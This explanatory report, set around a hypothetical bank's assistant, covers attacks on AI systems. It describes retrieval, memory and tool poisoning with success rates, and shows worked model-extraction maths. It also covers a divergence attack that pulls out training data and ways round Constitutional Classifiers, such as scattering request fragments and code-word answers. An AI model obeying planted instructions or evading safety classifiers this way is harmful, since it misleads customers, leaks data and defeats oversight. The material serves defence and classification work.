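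They tested 100 factual questions on each of three public databases and planted five texts per question. The table shows how often Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer under this attack and under three simpler ones that also used five texts.

| Database | Texts in the store | Question plus false passage | Question only | False passage only | Instruction to give the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
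| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 3% | 69% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 6% | 100% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 2% | 57% | 71% |

The full attack succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time across the eight models in the study. A large store gave little protection because a planted text only has to outscore the few texts closest to the question.

When used alone, the question was almost always retrieved by the search but hardly ever changed the answer. The false passage alone worked well on HotpotQA, where the search nearly always retrieved it, and worse on the other two databases, where the search often missed it.

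False facts also did better than instructions on all three databases, so it is risky to screen a store only for commands. But the comparison may understate how well injection can work, because the researchers used a single plainly worded instruction, and Ye and colleagues later found that the wording around a command makes a large difference.

The headline figures also need care. On Natural Questions, with five planted texts and five places in the context, the planted texts took 96% of the places, so the model seldom had to choose between a false text and a true one. The result is stronger evidence about how easily an attacker can control what the search retrieves than about how easily false text misleads the models. The scoring was also generous, since any answer containing the false one counted as a success. When the researchers read GPT-4's answers, the attack's success rate on Natural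 Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

### Fewer texts and newer models

A single planted text can't fill all five places, so it usually has to outweigh genuine ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that uses one text per question, and found that it outperformed earlier attacks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also limits the attack to one text per question. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses stricter scoring on two of the databases from the PoisonedRAG study, counting an attack as successful only if the answer contains the false claim and leaves out the true one.

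*PIDP-Attack* (2026) tested the PoisonedRAG method on gpt-oss-20b, a newer open-weights model from OpenAI. On Natural Questions, the method succeeded 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between trials. The researchers then combined planted passages with an injected query to steer the search and an injected instruction to steer the answer. This combination succeeded 96% of the time, but it requires an attacker who can tamper with the question as well as the document store, and it was less reliable on smaller models that follow instructions poorly. Because gpt-oss-20b is itself small, the 80% result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do, but it shows that the attack still works on a model newer than those it was designed on.

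The bank's store is probably easier to poison because it has far fewer texts than Wikipedia and covers far fewer subjects. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) tested a small store of policy rules. A single planted rule, 1.6% of the store (which implies about 60 genuine rules), reached the model's context for about 85% of prompts. The effect levelled off at 7.7%, or about five planted rules, when each context contained an average of 2.65 of them. These figures measure retrieval, so they don't show how often the model followed the planted rules.

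Planted texts can also affect questions the attacker never considered. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) added 85 poisoned items to a store of 12,053 harmless ones that a model used when writing code. It then tested the model on 50 tasks that the poison didn't target, though they involved the same kinds of security weakness. Poisoned items reached the context in eight tasks and led to insecure code in six. An investigator at the bank who finds one planted page should therefore check other questions as well as the one it seems to answer.

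### Memory that outlasts the session

Some assistants save notes from one session and add them to the context of later ones. A customer might like the bank's assistant to remember that she prefers short answers. An attacker who can get a note saved can influence every later session with that customer.

Some companies already try to influence AI assistants' memory for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to do this. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

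Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. A user may ask for advice weeks later and get a recommendation that the company planted, even if the company's web page is gone by then. The deletion test works here only if the engineer deletes the saved memory, because removing the page or the email that carried the link doesn't affect a note the assistant has already stored.

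The incident needs both of the labels Microsoft recorded, prompt injection for how the attack got in and memory poisoning for what remained afterward. The injection is best described as indirect because the user's click sends a message that someone else wrote.

Researchers at Cisco found a more serious route in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named the vulnerability MemoryTrap. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how it worked. A developer copied a project from the internet, the agent noticed that some software packages were missing, and the developer approved their installation. Malicious code then reached the agent's saved memory and its global hooks (scripts that can affect every interaction), and through the memory it influenced the system prompt. The effect persisted across sessions, projects and restarts of the computer.

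Deleting the project would not have removed it. Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, took user memories out of the system prompt, so a planted note no longer had such high authority. The label "memory poisoning" can also be incomplete. In MemoryTrap, the code got in through a software installation and changed configuration as well as memory.

### Poisoned tools

An agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* named an attack that exploits this arrangement "tool poisoning". It listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation company Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the affected providers, and warned that an attacker could steal data or make an agent take unauthorised actions.

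In this attack, the supplier of a tool hides instructions in the tool's description. If the bank connected a currency converter from an outside company, that company could use the description to tell the assistant to include the customer's account number in every request. Beurer-Kellner (2025) points out that users usually don't see these descriptions, so the customer would have no sign that anything was wrong.

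*MCPTox* (2025) classifies tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. The hostile text is in the tool's description, so it affects the agent's reasoning before the agent uses the tool, whereas in more familiar injections it arrives afterwards, in the tool's output. Instructions written for tool outputs worked much less well when the researchers moved them into descriptions.

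Willison also treats tool poisoning as prompt injection and notes two complications. A tool can be harmless when the bank approves it and change a week later. When an agent uses tools from several suppliers, a malicious tool can interfere with calls to a trusted one. For the deletion test, the engineer must therefore disconnect the suspect tool entirely, including its description, even if the log contains no calls to it.

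Two of MITRE's terms are easy to mix up. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers altered descriptions, hidden code and redirected outputs. If the currency converter copies whatever it receives to a criminal's server, the model hasn't been fooled, and the problem is ordinary malicious software. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* applies when a legitimate tool retrieves planted content. *Data poisoning* by Vectra AI reports a related attack from August 2026, in which researchers put text into log fields for a security agent to read. They measured a 90% success rate against one coding agent.

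### Where each framework files the fraudster's pages

The frameworks disagree about the two pages from the insurance partner's account.

| Framework | Page with a false telephone number | Page with a hidden command |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Indirect prompt injection, as "knowledge base poisoning" | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP list for LLM applications, 2026 | Data and Model Poisoning, possibly with Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Prompt Injection, possibly with Data and Model Poisoning |
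| OWASP list for agents | Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | RAG Poisoning | RAG Poisoning, with indirect prompt injection |

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list knowledge base poisoning as a technique of indirect prompt injection and give PoisonedRAG as an example. For generative AI, they put data poisoning under supply chain attacks. This separates attacks on training from attacks on a running system, which is the distinction the deletion test checks. But Zou and colleagues contrast PoisonedRAG with prompt injection because it plants knowledge instead of instructions. An investigator who reads "indirect prompt injection" in a report may search the knowledge base for commands and miss the page with the false number.

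OWASP's list for LLM applications has instead broadened its entry on poisoning. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* named pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data. The 2026 entry, according to Respan, covers any point where a system ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data. That suits a developer who wants to check everything that enters the system, and it gives the false number a suitable category. However, readers can no longer tell from the heading whether the weights are suspect. The definition that Vectra AI quotes also includes an "unsafe process", so an out-of-date fee page that a clerk uploaded by mistake might count, and whoever writes the report has to state whether there was an attacker.

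The separate entry for vector and embedding weaknesses concerns the similarity search. As Respan explains, many of these weaknesses can be exploited even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. The entry is useful for PoisonedRAG because it covers how the planted texts came to be retrieved. It also covers problems that involve no planted text, such as a shared store that returns one customer's documents to another, so a problem that fits the entry isn't necessarily poisoning.

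According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, OWASP's list for agents puts document stores, memory and context windows under one heading. This grouping draws attention to persistence but does not distinguish facts from commands. Invicti says OWASP intends this list for models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions, and the other list for models that serve as components. The bank's assistant can send email, so its designers need both lists.

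MITRE records the location most precisely. It has separate entries for document stores, saved memory, chat threads, tools and the data that tools retrieve, so an engineer can see from the entry what to delete. But its *RAG Poisoning* entry covers both false information and planted instructions, so an analyst has to record prompt injection as well when the page contains a command.

Whichever framework the bank uses, it should not write "poisoning" alone. It can describe the lost-card page as "retrieval poisoning, false facts only, weights unchanged" and the other page as "retrieval poisoning with indirect prompt injection, weights unchanged". It should add "weights unchanged" only after running the deletion test and ruling out a backdoor.

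## Telling model extraction from other leaks and thefts

Model extraction takes information out of a system without changing it, whereas poisoning and prompt injection change what the system does. Several other attacks with confusingly similar names also take information out and leave the system unchanged. Training data extraction recovers text the model learned from, prompt extraction recovers instructions hidden in its context, and model inversion, despite its name, targets the training data.

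NIST's taxonomy classifies nearly all of these as privacy compromises, so an investigator can no longer tell them apart by the attacker's goal and has to ask what the attacker took and how.

| What the attacker gets | How | Name | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters or architecture | Querying the model | Model extraction | NISTAML.031 |
| A model that behaves like the original | Training it on the original's answers | Distillation, which some definitions count as model extraction | AML.T0024.002 in ATLAS |
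| The file of weights | Breaking into a computer that holds it | Weight theft | AML.T0025 in ATLAS |
| Text from the training data | Querying the model | Training data extraction | NISTAML.038 |
| A likeness of the training data | Working backwards from the model's outputs or weights | Model inversion | NISTAML.032, under reconstruction |
| Whether a known record was in the training data | Measuring how well the model fits the record | Membership inference | NISTAML.033 |
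| A general fact about the training data, such as the share of customers in debt | Comparing the model's outputs with those of test models | Property inference | NISTAML.034 |
| The system prompt or other hidden context | Querying the model | Prompt extraction | NISTAML.035 |

The victims differ too. At the bank, the parameters are mostly the supplier's secret, the system prompt is the bank's, and the support chats used for fine-tuning contain customers' secrets. If staff record an incident only as a "model leak", the bank can't tell from the report whom to notify.

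### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

The mathematics of extraction is easiest to follow in a model much smaller than a language model. Suppose the bank also sells shops a fraud checker. A shop enters the size of a payment in thousands of pounds, *x*₁, and the number of years the customer has held the account, *x*₂. The checker returns the probability *p* that the payment is fraudulent. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

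*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + β))

The bank keeps *w*₁, *w*₂ and β secret. But as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a service that returns exact probabilities gives such secrets away. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + β

The shop can calculate the left side from the checker's answer, and the right side is linear in the three unknowns. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. Here *d* is 2, so a dishonest shop needs three queries.

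| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | β = −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4502 | −0.2 | *w*₁ + β = −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | *w*₂ + β = −1.5 |

The solution is β = −1.0, *w*₁ = 0.8 and *w*₂ = −0.5, which is the entire model. The shop can now calculate, without paying the bank for another query, that a £3,000 payment from a two-year-old account has a 60% chance of being fraudulent. It can also see that any payment below £2,500 from such an account scores under 50%, which could help a fraudster avoid detection. Tramèr and colleagues list both free use and evasion as motives for model extraction.

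The queries don't have to be realistic, so the attacker can use a payment of £0. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, points out that their only purpose is to set up equations. Those equations do have to be independent. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal β and the sum of the two weights, but not either weight alone. The attacker also has to know what kind of model it is. The survey estimates that attacks like this one need one to four queries per parameter, depending on the kind of model.

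Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying one model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Rounding the answers does little to prevent this. If the bank's checker returned whole percentages, the three queries above would still give weights of about 0.79 and −0.52. If it returned only "fraud" or "not fraud", the attack would be slower. Without probabilities, the researchers needed up to 100 times as many queries, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

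Tramèr's team recovered the exact parameters of some of its targets, so simple models like these are an exception to the rule reported by Vassilev and colleagues that queries can't produce an exact copy. The rule is more reliable for large neural networks.

### Finding a language model's hidden size

A language model has billions of parameters joined in ways that rule out a neat set of linear equations. Its last step, however, is linear. The model first condenses the prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, its hidden state *g*(*p*). The final layer then turns the hidden state into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

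*z* = *W* *g*(*p*)

*W* is a grid of weights with *l* rows and *h* columns, where *l*, the size of the vocabulary, is much larger than *h*, the size of the hidden state. For example, in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096. Each response therefore contains 32,000 scores, but they can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

A toy model with a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of four words shows how this gives the size away. Suppose its hidden state is (*a*, *b*) and its four scores are *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Three prompts might produce these responses:

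- *a* = 1, *b* = 2 gives (1, 2, 3, −1)
- *a* = 3, *b* = 1 gives (3, 1, 4, 2)
- *a* = 5, *b* = 0 gives (5, 0, 5, 5)

The third response is twice the second minus the first, so it adds no new information, and neither would any further response. An attacker who sees only the scores can count two independent responses and conclude that the hidden size is 2.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to commercial models. Computers round their numbers, so real responses are never perfectly dependent. The researchers therefore measured how much the responses varied in each independent direction and looked for a sharp drop to the level of rounding error. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, they counted 2,047 directions above that level. On GPT-2 Small, which has an official size of 768, they counted 757 because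 the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities, a form of the scores, for the five most likely tokens. It also let users apply a "logit bias", which makes chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers used this bias to raise different tokens into the top five in turn, then pieced together the full list from the results.

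The attacker can also recover *W* itself from the same responses, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix *G*. The ambiguity remains because *WG*, combined with a hidden state adjusted to cancel *G*, produces exactly the same scores as the original.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
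|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12, not carried out |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but withheld | $200 | $2,000, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but withheld | $800 | $8,000, estimated |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had proposed, among other remedies, refusing any request that uses a logit bias and also asks for log-probabilities, since the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination.

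This meets the definition in NIST's glossary, but it falls far short of stealing the whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers aren't linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for what they had recovered. The bank's assistant gives customers neither scores nor a logit bias setting, so they couldn't carry out this attack through the chat window.

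### What another $200 bought

A team with many of the same members had already spent $200 on queries to a related model and extracted training data instead. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found prompts that made gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, stop answering like an assistant and produce text like that on the web. Some of this text matched its training data word for word. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 separate examples, the longest over 4,000 characters.

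To avoid counting coincidences, the researchers counted text as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. Under ordinary prompting, only 0.02% of the model's output passed this test, so the model seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Their "divergence attack" raised the rate about 150-fold. Training the model to behave as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

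The researchers learned nothing about the model's hidden size, layers or weights from the 2023 divergence attack, and they could not have built a copy from the results, while the attack on the final layer revealed no training text. Although both attacks got secrets out of OpenAI's models using only queries, "model extraction" is therefore the wrong name for the 2023 attack.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the method worked less well on some later models, extracting very little from Gemini 1.5 Pro and meeting resistance from GPT-5-mini. Other methods don't need the model to diverge. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who gave models a single sentence from a *New York Times* article and recovered more of the article piece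 by piece. In general, the more of a text an attacker already knows, the more of it they can extract.

At the bank, the risk comes from fine-tuning on support chats. If a customer gets the assistant to recite part of a stranger's old chat, this is training data extraction only if the text came from the model's weights rather than the document store. An engineer can check with the deletion test, by disconnecting the store and repeating the request. She should also compare the text with the original chats, because models invent plausible addresses and sometimes attach real ones to the wrong person.

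A citation of NIST's identifier NISTAML.038 should also name the attack. NIST's index calls it "Data Extraction", but the section with that number also discusses stolen prompts and model extraction.

### Membership inference and model inversion

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive, as in Vassilev and colleagues' example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part reveals the diagnosis. If the bank fine-tuned a model only on chats with customers who had fallen behind on their loans, proof that someone's chat was in the training data would reveal the debt.

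A simple version of the attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given text. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below the average for those examples. Suppose that average is 2.0 and a customer's chat scores 1.4. The attacker would guess that the chat was in the training data, but could easily be wrong, because a chat made up of stock phrases scores low even if it wasn't. Better versions adjust the threshold for each record, or train test models with and without the record and compare the results.

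Membership inference can also help with extraction. Nasr and colleagues used such a test to separate memorised text from new text in a model's output. An attacker without a nine-terabyte collection to check the output against would need to do the same.

In model inversion, the attacker uses the model to work back towards its training data. It causes more confusion because its name suggests that the attacker recovers the model. The original version reconstructs a typical example of one of a classifier's categories. Suppose the bank has a model that recognises customers' faces at login, with one category per customer. An attacker could adjust an image until the model gave a high confidence score for a particular customer. The result might resemble her, but it would not be any of the photographs the bank had trained on. Where a category covers thousands of people, the result is only a kind of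 average.

Model extraction and model inversion also often occur together, and both can exploit detailed confidence scores. Inversion often works better when the attacker has the model's parameters, so Tramèr and colleagues describe extraction as a possible first step toward it. One variant of logistic regression stores some of its training examples in the model, so extracting the model reveals training data directly. A report on such a case needs to use both terms, extraction and inversion.

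A defense against leaks of training data may not prevent model extraction. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record, protects against membership inference and reconstruction. But Vassilev and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data, not the model.

### Hidden prompts and retrieved documents

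If a customer persuades the bank's assistant to repeat its system prompt, she learns what the bank's developers wrote but nothing about the model's weights. The same prompt would work with a different supplier's model. People sometimes call such a leak a stolen model, perhaps because a good prompt does much to make an assistant distinctive. Vassilev and colleagues say that companies may regard prompts as commercial secrets, and report that in some tests a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts.

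NIST's definition of prompt extraction covers any information in the context that the system would normally hide from the user. This includes a retrieved document that the assistant recited, even if the system prompt stayed secret. A report of a leak should state what was exposed, since a leaked instruction to be brief is embarrassing at worst, while a leaked document might contain another customer's details. It should also compare the leaked text with the original, because a model asked for its instructions can make up a convincing set.

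### Stolen files and side channels

A thief who copies the weights from a server gets all of them exactly, with no missing *G*. The bank keeps a licensed model on its own machines, so a break-in there could expose the supplier's weights. The evidence would be in the login and file-transfer records, while the assistant's chat logs might show nothing unusual. Model extraction instead involves many queries to the model and no break-in.

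Side-channel attacks fall between querying a model and copying its file. A side channel is an unintended physical or technical trace of a computation, such as the time it takes or the electromagnetic signals the hardware gives off. Researchers have used electromagnetic traces to recover simple neural networks, and Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs a computer's memory, to extract more complex ones. Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model, which is far more access than a customer has. Vassilev and colleagues classify these methods as model extraction, even though they describe the attacker as someone who submits queries. "Model extraction through a side channel" is a clear label, because the attacker works out the parameters from indirect evidence and never copies the file.

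### Whether distillation is model extraction

The rival firm that trained a model on the bank assistant's answers used distillation. Its model may be smaller than the supplier's and have a different architecture. MITRE's definition of model extraction includes distillation, but the definition in NIST's glossary doesn't, because copying a model's behaviour need not reveal its parameters or architecture.

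Early use of the term was closer to MITRE's. Tramèr and colleagues, whose attacks Vassilev and colleagues cite as the first of their kind, wrote that the attacker aims to "duplicate the functionality" of a model. NIST's section on extraction also covers rebuilding a model that performs about as well as the original, so its use of the term is looser than the glossary's.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between two goals of attackers, fidelity and accuracy, which explains much of the disagreement. Attackers who want fidelity try to recover the model's parameters so that their copy gives the same answer as the original to every input, mistakes included. Distillation usually serves accuracy, which means doing as well as the original on the tasks the attacker cares about, since a firm that wants a good banking assistant has no reason to copy its rival's errors.

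Another difficulty is that distillation is usually legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The bank might also use answers from its licensed model to train a cheaper one for simple questions. It would be using the same technique as the rival, and whether it had done anything wrong would depend on its contract with the supplier.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

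These questions became a public dispute in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic published the most detailed figures a year later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's answers. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June 2026 and later published figures, which The Jerusalem Post reports in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

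| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The first three campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, and Alibaba's about 43,000. An investigator looking for unusually busy accounts might have found Alibaba's but would probably have missed the others. Anthropic says it recognised the first three campaigns because many accounts were sending similar prompts, concentrated on a few valuable skills such as coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

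According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would be useful as training text. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could guide DeepSeek's own training. A lab can use another company's model for grading without ending up with anything like a copy of it, so even MITRE's broad definition fits that part of the campaign poorly.

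Other governments and companies have since joined the dispute. US agencies including the National Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory against six Chinese companies on 8 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

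China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory's claims as unfounded (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said the accusations had no legal basis, and added that some US companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It also complained of a "clear double standard" (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June 2026.

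The two sides disagree less about the technique than this exchange suggests. Anthropic also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". It objects that the companies used fraudulent accounts, broke its terms of service and got around its ban on commercial access from China. The ministry doesn't answer that complaint by defending distillation in general, and its point about US companies would be an answer only if those companies had broken similar terms. Chinese developers have published many of their models for anyone to use, so distilling those may not break any terms.

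Anthropic's post cites its own terms and regional restrictions, so the complaint is mainly an allegation of breach of contract, along with deception about who held the accounts. Fortune (2026) described it more broadly, writing that the companies had allegedly "violated corporate law".

Outsiders can't fully check the accusations because Anthropic describes its evidence without publishing it. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. But it gives specific figures and says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Even if the figures are right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved a model. EconoTimes also notes that the disclosures don't measure how far China's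 AI industry depends on distillation.

Newer methods make the term harder to apply. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd carried a report of Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. If so, they sent messages, some of them sensitive, to a company their customers hadn't chosen, which is a separate privacy problem. Labs may also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct querying. The buyer still distils the model but may never query it, so definitions that require querying don't cover this case.

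It is safest for the bank to call what its rival did "distillation" and then state the facts that make it objectionable. The entry could read: "Suspected distillation by a customer, using automated queries contrary to our terms of use. AML.T0024.002, ATLAS 2026.07. No evidence that parameters or architecture were recovered." If the bank's terms don't cover training on the assistant's answers, it should leave out "contrary to our terms of use" and ask its lawyers to change the terms.

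## Choosing a defence that fits the attack

If the bank bans distillation in its terms of use, it has grounds to act against a rival firm, but a stranger who emails the assistant never agreed to those terms. Technical controls can be just as specific, because each works on one part of the system and has no effect on attacks that don't pass through that part.

### Seven controls against four attacks

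In the table below, a control addresses the cause if it targets the weakness that the attack exploits. It limits the damage if the attack can still work but does less harm or is detected sooner. A jailbreak exploits gaps in what the model refuses, and prompt injection exploits the authority the model gives to untrusted text. Data poisoning relies on training data that nobody has checked, and model extraction relies on being free to collect large numbers of answers.

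| Control | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | **Cause, in part.** It teaches refusals but can't cover every phrasing | **Nothing**, because the request is an ordinary one. Training a model to rank instructions by source addresses the cause in part | **Nothing reliable.** A backdoor can survive it | **Nothing.** The model should answer each query |
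| Input and output classifiers | **Damage.** They block forbidden text that the model would have written | **Nothing** if they look for forbidden content; **damage** if they look for planted commands | **Damage**, but only if the bad behaviour is forbidden text. A wrong telephone number gets through | **Damage.** They can flag some requests that look like distillation |
| Separation of trusted and untrusted text | **Nothing**, unless the customer poses as someone with more authority | **Cause.** A stranger's words can't act as commands | **Nothing.** The fault is in the weights | **Nothing.** The attacker sends ordinary messages |
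| Limits on tools and permissions | **Damage** if the customer wants an action; **nothing** if he wants text | **Damage.** The assistant can't send what it can't reach | **Damage.** A poisoned model has no extra permissions | **Nothing.** Answers are enough |
| Data provenance and hashes | **Nothing.** The attack uses no stored data | **Damage** in the document store, where they help staff trace planted pages; **nothing** for email | **Cause.** They show who supplied the data and whether it has changed | **Nothing.** The attacker only reads answers |
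| Testing for triggers | **Nothing.** It looks for planted phrases | **Nothing.** The weights are unchanged | **Damage.** It may find a backdoor before release, but not poisoning without a trigger | **Nothing.** There is no trigger |
| Query limits and account monitoring | **Damage.** They slow repeated attempts and identify the account | **Nothing** against a stranger with no account | **Cause, in part.** They cap what one account can add to the training chats | **Cause, in part.** They make answers slower to collect, unless the attacker uses many accounts |

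A hash, like the checksum on a supplier's model file, only shows whether a file has changed. If the publisher of a public training list recorded hashes of the original pages, they would reveal that an attacker had bought an expired web domain and replaced the pages there. Hashes would not help against the fraudster who planted a false number in the support chats, because those chats are unaltered records of what he typed. To catch him, the bank needs to know which accounts wrote the chats and whether they have anything in common.

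*Behold Mythos!* reports a real example of classifiers used against model extraction: those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag requests related to distillation, as well as to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They might catch a request to write out reasoning for use as training text, but they would be less useful against the bank's rival, whose questions about card fees look like any customer's.

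A false telephone number on a planted page also gets past most of the defences in the table, including the separation of instructions from data. The bank can restrict who uploads pages, and it can have ordinary software insert numbers from a fixed record so the model never has to look them up.

### Constitutional Classifiers look for forbidden content

Willison and Pillar Security both warn that confusing jailbreaks with prompt injections leads to the wrong defence. Two defences from 2025 can be used to test that warning, because each was designed for only one of the attacks.

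In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic defend against jailbreaks with separate models, called classifiers, that read the main model's conversations and block harmful parts. They start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining school chemistry but restricts explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers have these translated, paraphrased and inserted into known jailbreak prompts, then train the classifiers on the results. One classifier reads the request, and the other rescores the answer after every token and can stop it midway.

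A prototype defence was tested by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all questions in a field, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, tested automatically on jailbreaks it had not seen in training, refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

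A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around this system. Attackers could scatter fragments of a request through something harmless, such as a program, and have the model put them together. They could also have the model answer in agreed code words, so that the output classifier, which checked the answer without the question, received what looked like a harmless text about food flavourings. These attacks made the model less capable, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers were worried by the difference between the two, because it suggested that someone could find an attack that reduced the model's capability less.

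Their remedy was an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question. It took 50% more compute to run, so they later put a lighter check in front of it, a linear probe that applies a simple formula to the main model's internal activity. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to the full classifier. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

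| System | Cost relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic. It clearly uses less compute than the older system, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

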